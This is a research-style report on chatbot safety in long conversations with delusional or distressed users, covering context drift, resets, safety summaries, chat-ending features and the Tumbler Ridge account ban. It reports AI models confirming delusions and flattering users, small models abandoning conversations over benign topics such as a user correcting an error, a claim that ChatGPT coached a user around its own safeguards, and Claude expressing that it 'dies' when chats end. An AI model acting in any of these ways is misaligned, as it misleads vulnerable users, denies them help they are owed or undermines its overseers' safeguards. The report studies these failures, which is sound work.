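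*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how conversation length affects a model's replies, using chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages, gave each stretch to a newer model, and had another model judge whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. They then repeated part of the test with more of the original conversation included before each stretch. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

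The researchers also checked whether the models were just copying bad behaviour already in the log. After they accounted for that, 100 extra messages still made the models about 4 percentage points more likely to give delusional replies and about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. They found no clear effect on flattery. The automated judge matched human ratings only 78% of the time, so small differences deserve little weight, but the result suggests that a long context weakens safety behaviour even when models aren't copying earlier bad behaviour.

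Other research shows that decline is avoidable. Luke Nicholls and colleagues at the City University of New York and King's College London played a fictional user called Lee, who believed the world was a computer simulation. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, they tested five models at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116 turns. GPT-4o denied having emotions or consciousness at the first message, but by the end it was calling itself "an emergent mind". Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro also did badly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious as the conversation went on, and Claude urged Lee to step away and call someone. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for testing only five models and using a loosely controlled script.

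This seems to conflict with *DelusionEval*, where a long history made the still newer GPT-5.4 worse. One likely reason is that GPT-5.4 had to continue conversations that mostly came from GPT-4o, full of replies it would probably never have written itself. A model that has been careful from the first message is continuing a careful conversation. If this explanation is right, moving a user to a better model in the middle of a bad conversation loses part of the benefit, so the provider should start a new session at the same time.

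*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16-turn conversations in matched pairs, in which the same distressed persona either did or did not hold a delusion. The six models tested detected distress about equally often in both versions, but directed the user to help up to 4.5 times less often when the delusion was present. These failures correlated much more strongly with how far a model had accepted the user's premises than with how warmly it had responded to the user's feelings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 53–61% for the three smallest models. A provider can therefore let its chatbot be kind in a long conversation, as long as the chatbot does not confirm delusions, such as a user's belief that he has broken the world's encryption.

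### Deleting the history works better than disowning it

If a user who suspects that a chat has gone wrong tells the model to forget the last hour and start over, the old messages stay in the context and the model still reads them.

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether such an instruction works. The experiment used factual multiple-choice questions, such as whether toads are frogs. (They are.) A simulated user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence, then withdrew the claim or asked for a reset. Shnaidman compared the probability the model now gave to the wrong answer with the probability it gave in a clean context:

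gap = P(wrong answer after the attempted recovery) − P(wrong answer in a clean context)

A gap of zero means the pressure no longer affects that answer. On the harder of two question sets, one model, Mistral-7B, still had a gap of 0.659 after a verbal reset, which asked it to ignore the user's earlier preference. The wrong answer was 66 percentage points more likely than it would have been in a new chat.

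The tests covered 14 combinations of seven models and two question sets. Having the user retract the claim, warning the model about it in a system instruction, or having the model check its own answer each restored clean behaviour in only two or three of the 14. Deleting the history restored it in all 14, but this is close to true by definition, because the model then sees almost the same text as in the clean test. It is more informative that replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11 combinations and rebuilding only the facts of the task worked in 12. When Shnaidman removed the pressure a few turns at a time, the models improved with each cut but did not fully recover until all of it was gone.

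Accuracy also rose, from 37% to 93%, when Shnaidman left the history in place and added trusted outside evidence drawn from the answer key. Providers have no answer key for real conversations, but Brooks also supplied outside evidence when he brought Gemini's verdict back to ChatGPT.

These were small open models answering quiz questions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would behave with a frightened user. The advice that a reset should remove the old text probably still applies, and a button that only adds "ignore the above" would probably give users false confidence.

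### Suggestions, break reminders and turn caps

The mildest form of reset is to suggest that the user open a new chat, as Adler recommends. People deep in a delusion may ignore the suggestion because they don't want a second opinion. Brooks did want one, and asked for it more than 50 times, but he kept asking the same chat, which could not give him one. When a user asks whether all this is real, the provider could also put the question to a model with an empty context and show its answer beside the usual reply. This would cost the provider very little, and the user would lose nothing.

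A break reminder is aimed at the user and leaves the model's context unchanged. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced gentle reminders to take a break during long sessions. Vasan had argued for firmer measures: the chatbot would interrupt very long conversations, suggest sleep and remind the user that it is not a superhuman intelligence. For somebody who is barely sleeping, a night's rest may help more than a new conversation. But if the user returns to the same thread in the morning, it still contains the same million words, so a reminder to rest would work better with an offer of a new session.

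Altman had said that when conversations went down a rabbit hole, the company tried to cut them off or suggest that the user think about something differently. Vasan saw no sign of either in the part of Brooks's transcript that she read.

A turn cap forces the user to start a new conversation. Microsoft tried one in February 2023, after early users of its Bing Chat published some alarming exchanges. *AI #1* collects several, including one in which the chatbot argued that the year was 2022 and told the user, "You have not been a good user." Microsoft limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. Users asked for longer chats, and the company began raising the limits within days. By June 2023 it allowed 30 turns per session and 300 a day.

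The cap was quick to introduce and did not require anyone to judge who was in danger. But it was crude, because it also cut off everyone who was editing a long document or working through a hard problem.

Brooks and ChatGPT exchanged more than 5,000 turns. A cap of 30 turns per session would have made him start again more than 160 times, but he could have explained his discovery afresh each time. Microsoft's original daily limit of 50 turns would have had a larger effect, because it would have allowed him only 1,050 turns over 21 days, about a fifth of what he used. A session cap limits how far the model can drift, but Brooks arguably had a more urgent need for a daily cap, which limits how much of a person's life the chatbot can take up.

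### Why a new chat may not be a new start

Since early 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier chats, and OpenAI turned this memory feature on by default. "When you start a fresh chat, it's actually not fresh," Toner said. Reports of delusional chats seemed to increase around the time the feature arrived, but this is weak evidence that memory caused them, since ChatGPT was also gaining users and becoming more flattering. A user who wants a true reset has to turn memory off as well as start a new chat, and someone in Brooks's state is unlikely to think of that.

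People also carry their beliefs from chat to chat. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026) studied the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm and counted 4,761 separate conversations, an average of about 250 per person. Many of these conversations may have been harmless, but the number casts doubt on the hope that starting a new one will end a delusion.

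A reset would also have frightened some of them. All 19 treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 had expressed romantic interest in it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes a recurring worry among them that someone would erase their "conscious" chatbot. A provider that wipes the thread without warning confirms that fear. It would be kinder to leave the old conversation readable and explain why the new one starts empty.

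### The warning signs disappear too

A reset deletes the text that distorts the model's responses, but that text is also the only record within the chat of how the user is doing. Brooks's chat contained a lot of nonsense about mathematics, along with the information that he had stopped eating properly.

Starting again was still worthwhile for Brooks, because Gemini's answer that the discovery was almost certainly false didn't depend on knowing about the missed meals. It would be a bad choice for the woman with the cat, because the new conversation would leave out her Monday messages, which were the most important context. Someone planning to hurt others may even welcome a reset, because it lets them spread requests over several innocent-looking chats. And if a model becomes more careful as a conversation goes on, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did with Lee, a new session loses that caution.

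Even when the record is kept, the model may not use it. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each contained five cues that meant little separately but were worrying together. The simulated user asked for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what was in the cupboard. In one version, all five cues were in the message at turn 21. In the other, they were scattered through the 21 turns. Both versions had the same length and tasks, so the researchers could separate the effect of scattering the cues from that of a longer chat.

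When the cues came together, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 replied as the support workers wanted in 26–59% of conversations. When the cues were scattered, they did so in only 3–6%, failing to connect the warning signs even though all of them were present. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 68–97% and 59–87%.

That slightly weakens the case against resets, because a provider loses less by deleting signs that its model would not have responded to. It is a much stronger argument for using something other than the chat model to track those signs.

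### Safety summaries: carrying over the warning without the conversation

OpenAI is trying to do this with safety summaries, the notes that could have linked Monday's despair to Tuesday's question about the cat. When it announced them in May 2026, OpenAI said that psychiatrists and psychologists had advised on when the system should write a summary, how much earlier conversation it should cover and how long the model should take it into account. The company separated the notes from ChatGPT's general memory, which personalises replies. It also trained ChatGPT to be more cautious in response to them, for example by calming the user or withholding details.

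OpenAI tested the changes on difficult conversations written to imitate high-risk situations, and counted how often the model gave the intended safe reply.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long chat | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several chats, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The gains within one chat presumably come from retraining the model to notice patterns, since the summaries carry information between chats. OpenAI does not say whether any of the four figures is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, and it gives no starting rates. If the model had answered safely in 40% of the long, difficult self-harm chats, a relative gain of 50% would bring it to 60%, and a gain of 50 points to 90%.

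OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more important because a summary that wrongly records a threat will make ChatGPT wary of an innocent person, who may never learn why. A summary that leaves something out does no more damage than an ordinary reset. Users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries in everyday chats, which suggests that they rarely notice such errors in those chats.

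The company ran all of these tests itself. According to Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis*, Adler has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. That is a reason to want the starting rates and some outside testing before relying on the summaries.

The basic design is still promising. Shnaidman's neutral summaries removed the user's advocacy and kept the rest, and they restored clean behaviour in most cases. A summary for Brooks could have recorded that he was hardly eating or sleeping, that he was contacting security agencies, and that he kept asking whether any of it was real, while leaving out all the claims that he was brilliant. A model starting from that summary would have had the benefit of a reset while keeping most of the information that a reset destroys.

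OpenAI's summaries did not cover delusions in May 2026, and extending them to do so would take some care. *Lost in Delusion* found that asking a model to assess the user's distress before replying backfired when the user expressed that distress through a delusion. The models did better when they first assessed whether the user was delusional and also received explicit guidance on how to respond, although the weakest models made this assessment unreliably. *AI Psychosis* (2026) likewise reports that models need not amplify delusional language, and recommends adjusting their replies to signals about where the conversation is heading. A summary about a user like Brooks should therefore name the false belief and tell the model not to build on it, since noting only that he seems upset could make things worse.

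### The privacy objection

Many people open a new chat to leave the old one behind. A woman who wrote about suicide one evening may not want the software to treat her as fragile when she later asks for a recipe. The summary is also sensitive in itself, because a few lines about the worst thing she has said are easier to read, leak or hand over to a court than hundreds of pages of chat.

The summaries are more proportionate than general memory because they are short and temporary, while general memory can carry far more about a person into every new session. But OpenAI's announcement does not give the retention period or mention any way for users to read a summary, correct it or turn the feature off. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for accuracy, so a right to correct them would have practical value.

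Keeping the summaries secret could also make them less useful. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less afraid to disclose things to a virtual interviewer when they believed it was fully automated. Some of that openness may depend on feeling that nobody is keeping notes. If users learn about the summaries from a news story, some will stop mentioning suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, so those thoughts won't appear in the summaries. OpenAI could reduce that risk by showing users what it has written about them, but it would have to time this carefully, because someone in a paranoid episode may take a hidden file as proof that they were right.

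## Claude and ChatGPT: ending a conversation

After a reset, the user can usually continue the old thread, but they can't continue a chat that has been ended. Adam Raine's parents want a court to make OpenAI end chats about self-harm, but the two best-known designs address other dangers. Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end chats in August 2025, mainly in case abuse harms the model. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would end chats in which a user shows a fixation on violence that could endanger other people.

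### How Claude ends a chat

Anthropic treats the feature as part of its research on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect. In *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company says it is highly uncertain about Claude's moral status and presents the feature as a precaution with little downside in case Claude has any.

Anthropic's decision to let Claude end chats drew on tests it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4. The model consistently avoided harmful tasks, including requests for sexual content involving minors and information that would help with terrorism. It showed what the company calls apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and it tended to end simulated conversations when it could. Most of this behaviour appeared after a user had ignored repeated refusals and attempts at redirection. Anthropic allows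 Claude to end a chat only at that stage or when the user asks.

Claude ends a chat by using a tool, which sends a command to the service to close the thread. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) summarises the instructions that accompanied the tool in July 2025. Claude had to try redirection many times and then give an explicit warning. If the user had asked to end the chat, Claude also had to check that they understood this was permanent.

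Those instructions ruled out ending a chat in cases of potential self-harm, suicide, mental health crisis or violent harm. Anthropic's public wording is narrower and covers only imminent risk to the user or others. If a man says he might hurt his brother one day, Claude should stay in the conversation under the July instructions but might be free to leave under the public wording.

Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice that Claude can end conversations. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that its journalist tried to get Claude to end a chat, but Claude kept talking. One attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a high threshold for ending chats. Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026) reports that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends chats. Without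 those figures, outsiders can't check the company's expectation.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, rejects the welfare argument because he says AI systems do not feel or suffer. He calls Anthropic's reasoning circular because the company trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. If he is right, Claude's apparent distress is no reason to let it end a conversation. The feature could still protect people, for example by closing the thread of a user who has asked ten times for help with an attack.

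### The rule against cruelty to models

Since 12 November 2026 Anthropic has also forbidden "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes the company as limiting the ban to extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". Users may still express ordinary frustration, such as swearing at Claude for breaking their code, push back, write dark fiction and do research on models.

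EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that ending the chat remains Anthropic's main response to such cruelty on Claude.ai, its website, and in Claude Code, its programming tool. The 2025 announcement of this ability named only Opus 4 and 4.1, in Anthropic's consumer chat products. EconoTimes does not list which models can now end chats in each product.

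The new rule makes cruelty to Claude a violation by the user as well as a reason for Claude to end the chat. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the wording on cruelty does not mention bans. But a general clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lets the company warn users, or limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects any violation. The policy therefore allows a ban for cruelty, although Anthropic presents ending the chat as its usual response.

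### ChatGPT and violent fixation

OpenAI announced its version of ending conversations on 30 October 2026 in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. ChatGPT will end a conversation when a user fixates on violence or on seriously harming another person, and several endings may lead to a suspension. This will apply to users of all ages, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

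A user can show a pattern of fixation without requesting anything forbidden. For example, a young man might ask about a different school shooting every night, with growing admiration for the shooters. Each question on its own could come from a history student. A model that judges requests one at a time has little to refuse, which is a good reason to intervene in the conversation as a whole.

This rule will be hard to apply because survivors, journalists, crime novelists and people with violent intrusive thoughts may all return to the same subject repeatedly. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI has not defined the warning signs and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

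OpenAI is also changing ChatGPT to give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. When a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that someone could misuse. After a chat is ended, it may therefore be stricter from the start of the user's next conversation.

OpenAI said the safeguards would begin rolling out "in the next few weeks". As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have confirmed that ChatGPT can now end chats. The October post did not give the number of chats ended or accounts suspended. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. The most useful figure in it would be how many endings human reviewers later judged to be mistakes, since the total alone can't show whether the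 system ends chats too readily.

### What the user can still do

| | Claude | ChatGPT, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Persistent abuse or harmful requests, after redirection has failed | Signs of fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone |
| How the chat ends | Claude uses a tool | Automatically |
| After one ending | The user can open a new chat at once, edit earlier messages and send feedback | The user can presumably open a new chat, since OpenAI plans for several endings |
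| After several endings | Anthropic's announcement sets out no further step, though its general rules allow account measures | OpenAI may suspend the account |
| Published count of endings | None | None |

Anthropic lets users edit an earlier message in a closed thread and continue from there in a new branch, so that they don't lose important long conversations. This helps someone who has spent weeks on a project and then lost their temper, but it weakens the ending as a safety measure because the new branch keeps everything before the edited message. If the conversation drifted over 200 turns and the user edits the last one, nearly all of the drift is still in the context.

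A teenager's suspension may also involve the family. OpenAI already notifies parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, and it is working on a similar notice for suspensions. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Those tests involved a different danger, but they are a reason to wait for evidence that notices about violence reach parents.

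### What an ending achieves if the user can return in seconds

Ending a conversation interrupts whatever was happening in it. A user who has worn down a model's resistance over 40 turns has to start again with none of those turns in the model's context. Someone typing in a rage gets a moment to do something else. The interruption has little effect on a calm, determined user, who can open a new chat with one click.

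An interruption also makes some sense as a welfare measure. If Claude can be distressed, and if the distress depends on what is in its context, a new chat starts without that distress. The user can resume the abuse, but has to build it up again. However, Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expressed a sense that it "dies" when a chat ends. Anyone who takes the model's distress as evidence should take this as evidence too, which makes ending the chat look less clearly kind.

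Ending a chat is a more forceful signal that something is wrong than another refusal, but how well it works depends on whether the user learns what the problem was. Claude's July 2025 instructions required a warning first, which gives the user a chance to change course. If a chat simply stops, the user may think it is a technical fault, and a suspicious user may take it as proof that somebody is watching.

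OpenAI has a more explicit sequence for people who seek child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced interventions that interrupt the behaviour and point the person towards help. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026), ChatGPT may first warn the user, and repeated violations may lead to permanent removal. A temporary suspension is also possible. The warning would be worth copying for violent fixation, where the user is less likely to know they have crossed a line.

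Under OpenAI's plan, several ended chats can lead to a suspension, so each one has a lasting consequence. A user who reopens the chat ten times has shown persistence that can't be seen in any single conversation. Ending a chat then becomes the first step of graduated enforcement, in which penalties start small and increase if the conduct continues.

Suspending an account only after several ended chats protects users from random errors much better than from systematic ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI suspends an account after three endings and the system wrongly ends 1 in 1,000 of an ordinary user's chats. That user has about a 0.015% chance of reaching three endings within 100 chats. A thriller writer who has 20 chats about a murderer, each with a 20% chance of being wrongly ended, has about a 79% chance of being suspended. (Both figures treat the errors as independent.)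 The second and third endings add almost no evidence about the writer, because the same misunderstanding caused all three. Somebody should read the chats before the suspension, or at least before a second one.

### When models choose to leave

Ensign and colleagues studied what models do when they can leave a conversation and have no strict instructions about when to do so. They took real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT, and had small open versions of Qwen, Gemma and GLM reply to every user message. Each model could leave by using a tool, by writing a set phrase, or by answering a question, inserted into the chat, about whether it wanted to continue.

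The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. The researchers thought these rates were overestimates. The conversations contained replies by other models, mostly older versions of ChatGPT, which had increased departures by up to four times in separate tests. The researchers could not fully explain why. They also estimated that 22% of exits under the question method were false. After correcting for both problems, they estimated real rates of 0.06% to 7%.

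Across a million conversations, that range means 600 to 70,000 endings. A provider could accept the lower number, but the higher one would infuriate users. Changing the method alone could shift a model's exit rate a long way within that range, so the rate is a poor measure of any settled preference.

The reasons for leaving are more worrying than the rates. Ensign and colleagues examined all 8,319 cases in which Qwen left a WildChat conversation under the question method. Many involved abuse or harmful requests, but Qwen also left when a user correctly pointed out an error, asked for role-play or raised a subject that might seem disgusting, including normal bodily functions. It sometimes left over mental health concerns, a message in capital letters or a discussion of writer's block. In some of these cases, its stated reason was that the subject was emotionally difficult.

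So a model with a free choice may end a conversation because the user is upset. This is good evidence for Anthropic's restrictions, which forbid the most harmful exits. The researchers cite Claude's tool as an example of careful calibration, though they suspect that a "last resort" rule also prevents some justified endings. One of them, Kyle Fish, works on model welfare at Anthropic, so this praise is not entirely independent.

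They also built BailBench, a test with ten prompts for each of 163 kinds of situation, and ran it on many more models. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open ones. These figures do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because 1,460 of the 1,630 prompts were requests for harmful help. Each prompt was also a single message, so BailBench leaves out persistent users and abusive users, the two groups Anthropic built the feature for.

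One result suggests that letting a model leave a conversation could be a useful second safeguard. Some users try to disable a model's refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks. In tests on two Qwen models, jailbreaks tended to reduce refusals and increase exits. In up to 34% of cases, the model would have complied but left when given the option, compared with 0–2% without a jailbreak. A provider could treat such an exit as a warning, even without closing the chat. The models were small and are now old, so someone would need to repeat the tests on current models before relying on the result.

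### The case for a chatbot that can hang up

In *Why AI should be able to hang up on you*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, O'Donnell (2025) argued that chatbots need a way to end harmful conversations. A chatbot can produce endless text that sounds human and authoritative, which can feed delusions or worsen a mental health crisis. O'Donnell criticised technology companies for largely avoiding this safeguard.

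The case for ending a conversation is strongest when the model is the source of the danger. Human listeners get tired, have to go to work, or lose patience, and their absence gives the other person time to think. Allan Brooks got no such breaks from ChatGPT in about 300 hours of conversation. If a model has confirmed a delusion in several hundred replies, its provider has little reason to trust the next one, and closing the thread at least prevents another reply in that conversation.

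Ending the conversation also gives the provider an alternative to redirecting the user again and again. Without one, the user may learn that refusals are temporary and that they lose nothing by trying again. When the chat ends, a user who kept trying loses at least the 40 turns they spent getting there.

There is also a commercial reason to require it from outside the company. Providers generally benefit when people use their products more, so they may be slow to build a feature meant to make somebody stop.

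But neither company's rule would clearly have applied to Brooks. He was polite to ChatGPT and wanted to protect the world's computers, so he was neither abusive nor fixated on violence. O'Donnell's argument is strongest for people like him, but no chatbot yet ends conversations with them.

### Why hanging up can hurt

A person who tells a chatbot at three in the morning that they want to die may have nobody else awake to tell. Some of the people Siddals and colleagues interviewed felt rejected by advice to seek help elsewhere. Closing the thread is a much blunter rejection, and no person takes over when it closes.

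The provider also can no longer see whether things are getting worse, and the user may move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The direct clinical evidence on keeping contact comes from crisis services, but Anthropic's exception for imminent risk already reflects this concern.

This is a strong objection to ending chats about suicide, but a weaker one to ending chats in general. For someone like Brooks, the problem was that particular thread, and he needed to keep talking, but to a person or system with a clearer view.

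A provider can make an ending gentler, as with a reset, by explaining it and leaving the old messages readable. It could also open a new chat beside the closed one, with a more careful model and a helpline. Ensign and colleagues suggest letting the model decline to reply without closing the thread, so that it can resume if the user calms down or changes the subject. This would suit an angry user better than a despairing one, who would be left without a reply.

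Another suggestion is to use timeouts of different lengths. Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, lets the model block a user temporarily, then extend the block or make it permanent if the conduct continues. This fits the penalty to the behaviour more closely than a single on/off decision. But the timeout covers all of the user's chats, so imposing one by mistake does more harm than mistakenly closing one thread on Claude.ai.

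Besides limiting the length of sessions, Microsoft let Bing's chatbot end conversations, either when a classifier intervened or when the model was in a confrontation with the user. Users complained that the chatbot did this too often. Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial replies. A company that ends conversations to avoid embarrassment will end many in which nobody is in danger.

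### Where the two rules meet

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules mostly apply to different people, as three invented users show.

In the first case, a man spends an hour thinking up ways to humiliate a chatbot because it amuses him. Claude can warn him and end the chat, and Anthropic's rule against cruelty now forbids this behavior. OpenAI's new measure does not apply because he shows no interest in hurting a person.

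The second case is the young man who admires school shooters. ChatGPT could end his chats and, after several endings, OpenAI could suspend his account. Claude would have little ground for ending the chat under Anthropic's public rule, because he is polite to the model and requests nothing forbidden. It would have to challenge his admiration in its replies. OpenAI's approach would keep him from sharing his obsession with ChatGPT, while Anthropic's would let Claude keep arguing against it. It is unclear which works better, and the answer probably depends on how well Claude argues.

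The third man writes that he is driving to his former workplace tonight to make his manager pay. In this case, the companies could act in opposite ways. Under Anthropic's exception, Claude should keep the conversation going. Unless OpenAI adds its own exception, ChatGPT could end it, because the message plainly suggests serious harm to another person.

Keeping him in conversation seems the better choice for the next few minutes. He might calm down, or reveal where he is and whether he has a weapon. Closing the chat would lose both chances and wouldn't stop the car. But continuing the conversation doesn't make his manager any safer if nobody at the provider reads what he has written. The remedy then has to come from outside the conversation, and the provider has to decide whether to call the police.

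## Tumbler Ridge: banning an account without telling the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user's account for gun violence. The company had people review the account and then banned it, but decided not to tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. A ban is the strongest step a provider can take without involving anyone else, and it did not protect the people she attacked.

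### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described how the company had handled the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account, but did not contact the police because, O'Leary wrote, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

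The victims' lawyers give a different account of how OpenAI reached that decision. They allege that OpenAI's investigations team judged the user a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that two employees allegedly made this recommendation.

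Complaints filed in September 2026 also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it without first-hand knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he does not address whether any reviewer recommended a referral.

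Both sides could be right about the reviewers, because OpenAI's threshold required a threat to be imminent as well as credible. Two employees may have believed that this person could shoot somebody, while the company saw no sign that she would do it soon. If so, the decision not to tell the police depended more on the threshold than on who applied it.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, including those banned for violence, but it did not detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

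On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. The B.C. government (2026) counted another 27 people wounded.

As of 5 December 2026, the full chats were still under seal. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a September report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on getting around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. If that is accurate, the model was giving unsafe replies before anyone considered what to do about the account, and a second account would have given her access to the same model with the same weakness.

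### How an account reaches a reviewer

Besides classifiers, OpenAI uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Hash-matching and blocklists do little to detect someone describing a new plan in their own words. Finding a potential attacker therefore depends mostly on software that interprets what users mean, which makes more mistakes than matching against a list.

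OpenAI also employs investigators who search for particular kinds of abuse. In a 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI gave scams as an example and said it also accepts reports from outside the company. What the investigators find depends on what OpenAI asks them to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when they were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. The June 2025 flag shows that OpenAI was looking for gun violence by then.

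Reviewers send a flagged case to investigators only if it shows signs of serious real-world harm. The investigators use structured criteria to assess the overall risk before OpenAI decides whether to refer the case to the police. A ban is meant to take effect immediately and can extend to the user's other accounts, though the user can appeal.

A reviewer deciding whether to ban a user needs to know whether the user broke a rule, and can usually tell from the transcript. Deciding whether to refer the user to the police requires predicting what a stranger will do. That depends on whether the person owns a gun, has threatened anybody before or is getting treatment, and OpenAI generally can't see any of this.

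The police can find out much of this, which is a good argument for calling them before the provider is sure. But a police officer who receives a frightening transcript can't easily ignore it, and could search, detain or charge someone who was never dangerous.

### The old threshold and the new one

O'Leary said the June 2025 decision depended on whether there was credible and imminent planning. Later that year, reviewers could report someone to the police if they judged the person to be an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*.

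The newer criteria still refer to imminent and credible risk, but OpenAI no longer expects a user to spell out the target, the means and the timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. In April 2026, OpenAI said it notifies the police when a case meets the criteria, which is firmer than Gizmodo's summary of the earlier rule, under which reviewers "can" do so.

O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the account to police if it discovered it today. This is a significant admission, but OpenAI made it already knowing what the user had done, whereas reviewers in June 2025 had a transcript from before the attack. To judge the new criteria, an outsider would need to know how many other accounts from that month OpenAI would now refer. If there are a dozen, the old threshold was plainly too high, but if there are 5,000, the new one would send police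 after thousands of people to reach one killer, and they might miss her case among the rest.

The statement also leaves the meaning of "imminent" unclear. The attack came about eight months after the ban, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense. If the new protocol would still have covered the account, either OpenAI now reads the chats as pointing to something sooner, or it uses "imminent" to mean something closer to "serious enough that waiting would be reckless". The second meaning is more sensible for mass violence, since people may think about an attack for a long time. But it also covers many more people who will never commit one, and OpenAI should say so if that is what it means.

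O'Leary said OpenAI had changed its protocol over the "past several months" and consulted experts "several months ago", so at least some of this work came before the shooting. She gave no date for the new criteria and did not mention any review of old cases. If the new criteria were already in use by, say, December 2025, reviewing recent bans for violence could have led to a referral weeks before the attack. Repeating the review whenever the threshold changes would take fairly little work, because staff have already picked out the accounts, but the provider would have to keep banned users' chats.

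### What closing the account achieved

The ban stopped whatever Van Rootselaar was getting from ChatGPT through that account, at least until she opened another one. She also learned from it that somebody had noticed. Knowing this may deter some users and make others more careful about what they type.

OpenAI told nobody but the user about the ban, so no parent, doctor, teacher or police officer learned anything from it. OpenAI describes most bans, including those for violence, as a matter "directly between OpenAI and the user". That is reasonable for spam, but if a user is planning to shoot people, telling only that user warns nobody else.

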